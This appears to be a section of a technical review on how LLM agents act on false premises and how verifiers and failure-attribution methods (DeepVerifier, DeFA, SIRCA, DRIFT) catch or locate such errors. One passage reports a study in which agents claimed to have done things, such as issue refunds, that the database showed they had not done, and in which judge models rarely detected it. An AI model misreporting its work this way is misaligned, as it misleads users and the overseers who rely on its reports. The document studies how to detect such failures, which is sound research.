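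Careful review also takes time. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the planted error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 planted errors that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This result is tentative because those 11 cases came from only six people. If it holds, a silent error is especially hard to catch after a run of good answers.

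### Giving every assumed fact its own subgoal

The person's correction can be turned into a general rule: if a subgoal needs a fact that the user didn't state, the plan must establish that fact first. Under this rule, the route tree would look like this:

```
1      AND  report the route between the two home cities
1.1         settle whether the years mean the game or the season
1.2    AND  establish the starting city
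1.2.1       look up the 1980 champions
1.2.2       look up their home city and note it with its source
1.3    AND  establish the destination
1.3.1       look up the 1991 champions
1.3.2       look up their home city and note it with its source
1.4         enter the two noted cities in the map
1.5         note the route and the travel time
```

Subgoal 1.4 doesn't name a city, so the agent has to take both cities from its notes. If the agent can't find the 1991 champions, subgoal 1.3 fails, and StructuredAgent's code deletes 1.4 and 1.5 and requests a repair. A missing fact therefore produces a failure signal, whereas in the original plan the model's guess hid that the fact was missing.

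Subgoal 1.1 is different because an encyclopedia can't settle it. A list of champions gives the season and date of each game, but not whether the user meant the 1980 season or the game played in 1980. The published correction skips this decision and has the agent search Wikipedia for "1980 Super Bowl Champion", which could lead to Pittsburgh or Oakland depending on the page the agent finds.

The agent could choose one reading, apply it to both years and state its choice in the answer. This would at least rule out the original mixture of the two readings. The agent could also report both routes with an explanation, but they would have to be under an AND node so that it works out both. This works well here because a second route takes only a few more steps, but it becomes impractical when a task has several ambiguous words. The ambiguity of "home" could already double the number of routes.

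The agent could also ask the user. Lobo and colleagues don't list asking the user a question among StructuredAgent's operations, so someone would have to add it. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study liked clarifying questions, especially when the agent asked them all at once. However, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every decision would overburden users. A question is probably worth the interruption when the readings lead to very different answers, as they do here.

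Lookups have a cost as well. Suppose the model's memory is right with probability $q$ and a lookup gives the right fact with probability $r$. If a lookup costs $c$ and a wrong answer costs $L$, the lookup is worthwhile when

$$(r - q)\,L > c$$

With $q = 0.90$ and $r = 0.98$, the lookup is worth doing only if a wrong answer is at least 12.5 times as bad as having to do the lookup. Driving to the wrong city is easily that bad. For a fact that the model almost never gets wrong, such as the capital of France, the lookup is a waste of time.

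The agent has to estimate $q$. If the model is wrongly confident about Washington, the estimate will be close to 1 and the agent will skip a lookup it needs. A safer rule would depend on where a value came from instead of how confident the model is. Before the agent types a value, program code could search for it in the user's request and in the pages the agent has read. "Washington, DC" would be in neither, so the code would require a lookup.

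This rule would also stop the agent at "Pittsburgh", which was correct, and at many harmless search terms that the model generated itself. It would miss errors like the one about the Earl of Eglinton's grandmother, where every name had a source. Lobo and colleagues didn't test a rule of this kind, so its benefits and false alarm rate are unknown.

A lookup can also go wrong. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang et al., 2026) reports 555 mistakes in the failed runs of an agent that does online research. The largest group were mistakes in finding sources, such as consulting the wrong evidence or relying on a generic search. Looking a fact up is still usually less risky than relying on the model's memory.

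### Checking the finished answer against sources

Wan and colleagues used these mistakes to build DeepVerifier, which checks an agent's answer after the agent has finished. It works in three stages:

1. A model summarizes the run, listing the sources the agent visited at each step and what it learned from them. The model compares this summary with a list of common mistakes and writes up to three short questions about the weakest points.
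2. A second agent looks up the answers on the web.
3. A judge model reads the results and scores the original answer from 1 (entirely incorrect) to 4 (entirely correct).

The questions, such as whether a certain source supports a certain claim, are much narrower than the original task. Wan and colleagues rely on the idea that checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

They tested this on 90 web tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and then removed either the lookups or the step that writes small questions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

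| Version | Wrong answers rejected (of 42) | Correct answers rejected (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 |
| Without lookups | 6 | 0 |
| Without small questions | 20 | 3 |

Without lookups, DeepVerifier caught obvious failures but accepted most answers with a subtle factual error. Without the small questions, it tended to solve the whole task again and make the same mistakes as the first agent. The small questions helped it reject ten more wrong answers but also seven more correct ones, so its total number of right verdicts rose only from 65 to 68.

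When DeepVerifier rejects an answer, it can send feedback to the original agent, which then tries again. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this raised accuracy on all of GAIA from about 52% to a peak of 60% after four rounds, and to 59% after ten. On XBench-DeepSearch, a set of Chinese search tasks, accuracy rose from 41% to 47% after two rounds and then fell back to 44%. Accuracy declines partly because DeepVerifier keeps rejecting some correct answers, which the agent then replaces with wrong ones. The peaks also slightly overstate the benefit, because a user wouldn't know in advance which round would be best. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on GAIA rose by only about 3 points.

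DeepVerifier would have a good chance of catching the Super Bowl error. The summary would list OpenStreetMap as the only source, leaving the claim about the 1991 champions unsupported. A natural question would be "Which team won the 1991 Super Bowl, and where is it based?" But if the second agent found a page that lists champions by season, it would confirm Washington. The judge would then have to notice that Pittsburgh doesn't fit the by-season reading of the year.

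Each round adds a summary, up to three web searches and a verdict, which is a lot of extra work to check a three-click task. That work is easier to justify for long research tasks, where the original runs averaged 8.2 million tokens.

### Why rereading the agent's notes isn't enough

StructuredAgent's completion check resembles the version of DeepVerifier without lookups, which caught only 6 of 42 wrong answers. StructuredAgent's check has even less information, because it reads only summaries by the same model that wrote the plan, and these will match whatever the model believed when it wrote the plan.

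Model judges also tend to rate a conversation as successful when it ends confidently. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer-service calls in which the agent claimed to have done something, such as issue a refund, but the database showed that it hadn't. Five judge models read these conversations alongside successful ones. Their accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best result across all judges and prompts was 0.64, from a judge that didn't see the agent's closing message.

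Advani also trained a simple classifier on the words in these conversations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. According to the study, flagging the most suspicious 10% of conversations finds 72% of false successes with the classifier but only 13% with the best judge. This comparison is unfair to the judge because about half of the conversations in its test were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have found only about 21% of them by flagging 10%. The AUROC scores don't have this problem and still clearly favour the classifier. But a word-based classifier probably wouldn't help with the Super Bowl answer, because a route to the wrong city reads like a route to the right one.

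The judge models in that study are now old, and judges can do well when the error is visible. *AgentSynth* (2025) altered the results of successful computer tasks so that they narrowly missed the goal, for instance by saving a file under almost the right name. A model judge wrongly accepted only 12% of these. A judge can detect a wrong file name by comparing it with the task, but it can't check "Washington" this way because the task says only "the 1991 Super Bowl champions".

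A judge could still notice that the claim has no support. The Universal Verifier, built by Rosset and colleagues, gives screenshots priority over the agent's statements, and no screenshot from the Super Bowl run would show who won. People who had already judged a set of web runs changed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure because it had pointed out something they had missed. This kind of check can show the agent or the user what still needs a lookup, but it doesn't establish which team won.

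### Reading results back with code

Program code can avoid some of the weaknesses of model judges because it reads the exact state of an application. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 finished computer tasks. Code written for each task agreed with human verdicts on 113 of them, and a model judge with the same checklist agreed on 95. But whoever writes such code has to know what the correct result looks like, and when a user asks a new question, nobody has recorded facts such as the right city for the code to check against.

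Code can more easily check that an action did what the agent intended. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes Minitap, an Android phone agent that does this whenever it enters text. It selects the field, types, reads the field back where possible, and compares the result with the intended text. In 387 checks, Minitap found 14 mismatches and then corrected only two of them.

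Favreau and colleagues measured how much each part of the system contributed on 90 tasks from AndroidWorld, a benchmark of everyday phone tasks. The full system completed 79.4% of them.

| Part removed | Change in success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work among five model-based agents | −26.1 points | −35.6 to −16.7 |
| Text comparison by code | −0.6 points | −7.2 to +6.7 |
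| Final check of the goal | −3.3 points | −10.6 to +3.3 |

Dividing the work among five agents clearly mattered. One plans an ordered list of subgoals, and the others track progress, read the screen, choose actions and carry them out. The 26 points therefore reflect this whole division of labour and don't measure the effect of AND/OR trees. On a second benchmark with much shorter tasks, a single agent with the same checks did slightly better. The full system also took 281 seconds per AndroidWorld task, compared with 137 for a basic single agent.

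Removing the text comparison made no significant difference. This doesn't show that reading text back is useless, because the model still received both the intended and the actual text and could compare them itself. Mismatches were also rare, so the comparison had few chances to help.

In the Super Bowl task, the comparison would have reported a match, because the agent intended to type "Washington, DC" and the field contained "Washington, DC". Reading the field back only tests whether its text matches the value in the plan, so it can't catch a false premise that makes the planned value wrong. A successful check could even do some harm if a later model call, or the user, takes "match" as evidence that the destination is right.

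Minitap's final check is more likely to catch a false premise. It tests every requirement in the user's request against evidence from the device and treats the agent's statements as unproven. Applied strictly to the Super Bowl task, it would find no evidence on the screen about the 1991 champions and send the agent back to plan again. But the check can be too lenient. In one of 13 runs of the final system, the agent misplaced a point on a route and the check still accepted it.

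A check has to come before a wrong answer can do harm. For route planning, checking the finished answer is early enough, because a wrong route does no harm until someone drives it. But if the agent is buying coffee filters, a check after the purchase can only start a return. Magentic-UI prompts the user to approve irreversible actions, but the user may well approve a reasonable-looking order for basket filters that don't fit. The agent therefore has to look up which filter fits before it pays.

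## After a wrong answer, can the faulty subgoal be found?

The faulty subgoal can sometimes be found. DeFA, one of the best automatic methods of late 2026, identifies the exact step that made a run fail in about half of cases on a standard test, but in fewer than one in five when the run is long. A planning tree seems to help when it has recorded a failure, but it would have recorded none in the Super Bowl task.

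### The step that would have changed the outcome

The root cause of a failed run is the earliest step whose correction would have led to success:

$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{correcting step } t \text{ and continuing from there leads to success}\}$$

In the Super Bowl run, $t^*$ is the first model call, where the model wrote "Washington, DC" into the plan. Correcting the city when the agent later typed it would also have worked, but $t^*$ is the earliest step where a correction would have. The failure shows only when somebody checks the finished answer, and every step in between follows the plan.

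Under this definition, though, a run can have no single root cause. If two separate steps each introduce a wrong city, correcting only one may still leave a wrong route.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding et al., 2026) describes a failure much like the Super Bowl one. An agent had to use Wikipedia to identify the college in Pennsylvania where "The Chair" was filmed, then look it up on a map. At step 3, the agent clicked on "The Chair (2007 film)", the wrong production, and the rest of the run followed from that choice.

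An automatic analyser traced the failure to step 3 by comparing the run with successful runs of the same task. It looks for the first action that differs in meaning from what the successful agents did. If an agent got stuck in a loop, the analyser marks the step that led into the loop. However, the first difference isn't always an error, because a task can have several valid routes. Anyone who has a successful run already has the answer, so this method is more useful to developers than to users. The analyser's results matched human labels on 37 of 40 failures, but the labels covered the type of failure and not the step.

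When no successful run exists, one can try to produce one. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) kept the first $k$ steps of a failed travel-planning run and had a model continue from there. The largest $k$ that still led to success showed where the error became locked in. Of the 20 failures they could label this way, the error was locked in at the first step in 4, partway through in 14, and at the last step in 2. This fits the earlier finding that faults usually enter a run well before the failure is visible.

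The method is noisy, since a single trial came within one step of the majority label in only 63% of cases. It also depends on the continuing model's factual accuracy. If that model also gives Washington as the 1991 winner, it will fail from every starting point, even an empty plan.

Guessing that the first step caused the error doesn't work well either. AgentDebug, an earlier diagnostic tool, identified the first step as the cause in 60.4% of 874 cases, far more often than the 4 in 20 that Zhang and colleagues found.

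### Does the tree make a failure easier to diagnose?

Lobo and colleagues tested this on 15 Amazon shopping tasks that both StructuredAgent and AgentOccam had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 read each agent's full run, along with a list of the constraints the agent hadn't met, and wrote a diagnosis with a root cause, the critical steps and a fix. Each run contained a flat list of steps and notes, and StructuredAgent's runs also contained the tree, with the status of every node.

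Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the two diagnoses for each task. The diagnoses were labelled only "Agent A" and "Agent B", in random order. These are the combined verdicts:

| What the judges compared | StructuredAgent better | AgentOccam better | Tie | StructuredAgent's share of decided verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in locating the failure | 363 | 40 | 73 | 90.1% |
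| Enough detail to repair the agent | 164 | 64 | 248 | 71.9% |
| Clarity | 274 | 108 | 94 | 71.7% |
| How easily an engineer could apply the fix | 310 | 116 | 50 | 72.8% |
| Overall preference | 362 | 99 | 15 | 78.5% |

The roughly 480 verdicts in each row come from only 15 tasks. Lobo and colleagues used four wordings of the diagnosis prompt and four of the comparison prompt, so each judge gave up to 16 verdicts per task. They report a probability below $10^{-36}$ that the overall preference arose by chance, but their calculation treats every verdict as independent. If each task counted once and StructuredAgent's diagnosis were better on 12 of the 15, a result at least that good would occur by chance about 1.8% of the time. That would still be some evidence for the tree, but far weaker than the published probability implies.

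The test also didn't establish the root cause of any failure, so a diagnosis that confidently named the wrong step could have been judged more precise. And because each diagnosis was about a different run, StructuredAgent's failures may have been easier to describe.

For false premises, the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. In all 15 runs, the code had marked StructuredAgent's root as pruned, so the tree already showed a failure. Lobo and colleagues attribute the advantage in precision to the statuses, which point the diagnosing model to the subgoal that failed. In the Super Bowl run, the root and all four subgoals would most likely be marked "success". A model that relied on these labels would look for the problem elsewhere, perhaps in the wording of the final answer.

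The descriptions in the tree could still help, because the third subgoal includes a city that the user never mentioned. The diagnosis prompt forbids the model from adding facts that aren't in the run, so the model couldn't say that the Giants won. But it could say that no page supports Washington, which is enough to identify the faulty subgoal.

### Tracing how each step used earlier ones

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reconstruct the connections between steps from the record of a run, so their method doesn't need a planning tree. It works as follows:

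1. A language model works out the agent system's conventions, such as which message is the reply to which request. Program code uses these rules to link the steps.
2. The code divides a long run into segments. For each segment, the model reads the full text plus summaries of all the others, and adds links wherever a later step uses information from an earlier one.
3. The model lists steps that may have violated the task's requirements, including steps that left out something necessary.
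4. For each suspect, the model traces where the error came from and whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected it. This produces a second graph, which shows how the failure spread.
5. A final model call compares the suspects. It considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether doing so would have changed the outcome, then names one decisive error.

In one example, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the lists at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of the correct six. The retrieved table had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent had used the film just below it, *Wonder Woman 1984*. The retrieval was correct and the final answer only repeated the mistake, so DeFA identified step 16 as the source of the error, which matched the human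 label.

Deng and colleagues tested DeFA with three backbone models on Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which people had marked the step that caused each failure.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact step, one model reading the whole run | 17.9% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Exact step, best of seven other methods | 43.5% | 39.1% | 42.4% |
| Exact step, DeFA | 52.7% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
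| Within three steps, one model reading the whole run | 68.5% | 72.8% | 60.9% |
| Within three steps, DeFA | 71.7% | 69.0% | 69.0% |

DeFA is clearly better at identifying the exact step, but a model that only reads the run gets within three steps almost as often as DeFA does. For a person who will read that part of the run anyway, the graphs may add little. They matter more if a program will repair the identified step.

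The links help DeFA choose between suspects. With GLM-5.2, the correct step was among the suspects in 83.2% of runs. Hiding the second graph's links from the final model call, while keeping the same suspects, lowered exact accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%.

Errors in long runs remain difficult to locate. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. On 300 text-based runs from Who&When Pro, it found the step 76.3% to 80.3% of the time, but the errors in that benchmark were planted deliberately. A single reading was enough to find about 70% of them, so planted errors are probably easier to find than natural ones.

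The diagnoses can be useful even when imperfect. Deng and colleagues used them to revise written instructions for agents that edit spreadsheets. On 100 new tasks, agents using the revised instructions were 6 to 15 percentage points more accurate than agents using the instructions from the original diagnostic module.

In the Super Bowl run, the destination would have no link to any earlier source. DeFA could catch this at the third stage as a lookup the agent skipped. But if the diagnosing model would also output that Washington won, it may not flag the omission.

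### Starting from the user's complaint

A user's complaint can include a fact that the diagnosing model lacks. If the user writes "The Giants won in 1991, so why does this route go to Washington?", the search for the faulty subgoal can start from the word "Washington".

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from a user's complaint. In its example, an agent assumes at step 5 that a network parameter is 40 without opening the configuration file, reuses the number at step 12, and presents a wrong result at step 20. The user then objects that the configured value is 42, and SIRCA works back from that message in four stages.

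First, code turns the log into a numbered list of reasoning steps, replies, tool uses and user messages. A model then picks out the complaints and records what was wrong and what the user expected. Code checks the model's quotations against the log.

In the third stage, SIRCA collects earlier steps that share words, numbers or files with the complaint, along with others that a model considers relevant. The model gives each step a role, such as origin, propagation or manifestation of the error. It also scores how much of the error the step introduced ($a$) and how much it inherited ($h$). In simplified form, the strength of a step as an origin is

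$$O = a(1 - h)$$

With invented scores, step 5 might have $a = 0.9$ and $h = 0$, which gives 0.9. Step 12, which only reuses the number, might have $a = 0.3$ and $h = 0.8$, which gives 0.06. SIRCA multiplies each result by the strength of the path connecting that step to the complaint.

In the last stage, a model proposes up to four repairs, such as reading the configuration file at step 5. Code tests them, alone and in combination, by deleting the affected steps from the graph. If $T$ is the total strength of all paths to the complaint, a repair blocks

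$$B = 1 - \frac{T_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{before}}}$$

of the error's spread. SIRCA looks for a combination that blocks at least 80% and that the model also rates as sufficient to resolve the complaint.

Deleting a step from the graph doesn't rerun the agent, which is an advantage if the original run placed an order or changed a live network. But it tests only the graph, so if the model drew the wrong links, a useless repair can appear to work.

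One possible role is a missing action, a necessary step the agent never took, such as the lookup in the Super Bowl task.

Jiang and colleagues tested SIRCA on 50 runs from telecommunications work, each with one or more labelled root causes and a real complaint about what went wrong. Even with the complaint, SIRCA found at least one root cause in only 47.3% of runs, compared with about 42% for a model that read each run once. It found more of the labelled causes overall (36.4%, compared with about 27%), but only 19.6% of the steps it named as causes were correct, compared with 23.2% for the single reading.

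The researchers also tested SIRCA on Who&When, which has no complaints, so they wrote substitutes from the failure information. SIRCA identified the exact step in 44.4% of the 126 runs by automatically generated agent teams, compared with about 32.5% for the best baseline, CHIEF. On the 58 longer runs by hand-built teams, it scored between 22% and 31%, depending on the backbone model. For this test, SIRCA had an extra stage that used the correct answer to the task. Over all 184 runs, its average across five backbone models is about 39%, below DeFA's 49% to 53%, although the two studies used different models.

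Precise feedback may be more useful for repairing a plan than for explaining it. PIVOT, a system by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the part of a run that the evidence supports and rewrites the rest. With Claude Opus 4.6, it solved 55.8% of shopping tasks when the agent judged its own work. It solved 98.3% when the benchmark's checker told the agent which requirements it had missed, but not how to meet them. A real user usually can't provide such complete feedback, and a user who doesn't know who won in 1991 can't report that the answer is wrong.

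### Looking for the first unsupported claim

An auditor can also ignore the outcome and check the support for each claim in the run. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (June 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues did this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. They divided 2,790 runs into spans, each a stretch of work with one local aim, and experts marked the spans that contained harmful errors. A span contained an error if the agent treated an unsupported claim as settled, but failed searches and tentative guesses didn't count.

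Only 2.9% of the retrieval spans were errors, compared with 60.5% of the spans in which the agent chose between candidates.

One question asked which fruits in a painting by Janet Fish had also been on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in October 1949. The agent found a description that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, and treated it as a complete list. Its later searches referred to pears and bananas, but the agent concluded that the painting had no bananas and that the question was mistaken, without rechecking the list. The correct answer was pears and bananas. Unlike the Super Bowl premise, the agent's list had a source, but the source didn't show that the list was complete.

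The researchers' auditing system, DRIFT, keeps a ledger of such claims. It records where the agent introduced each claim, where the agent first relied on it and which later spans used it. DRIFT then rates the evidence for each claim as direct, weak, missing or conflicting, and traces which unsupported claims affected the answer. In the Super Bowl run, the ledger should contain the claim that the 1991 champions came from Washington, with its evidence marked as missing.

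DRIFT is much better at finding errors than at identifying the first error in a run. On 1,000 selected runs, it identified the first error span in 19.9% to 24.1% of cases, depending on the model. Without DRIFT, the same models identified it in 10.3% to 15.7% of cases. On the 400 hardest runs, DRIFT's best result was 12%. The runs averaged about 12 spans, so a random guess would be right at least 8% of the time.

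The first error is easy to miss. On a question about a snooker match, the agent settled on the wrong match in the first span, before checking it against the clues. Six spans later, it used the winner's career dates to satisfy a clue about the loser. Without DRIFT, most models flagged only this visible contradiction. With DRIFT, Claude and DeepSeek marked all four error spans, including the first.

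However, the first unsupported claim isn't necessarily the root cause. Experts found at least one error span in 97.3% of the failed runs, but also in 36.9% of the successful ones. In some of those successes, the agent recovered from a mistake, and in others it reached the right answer without enough evidence. To show that a claim caused a wrong answer, someone has to correct the claim and see whether the answer changes.
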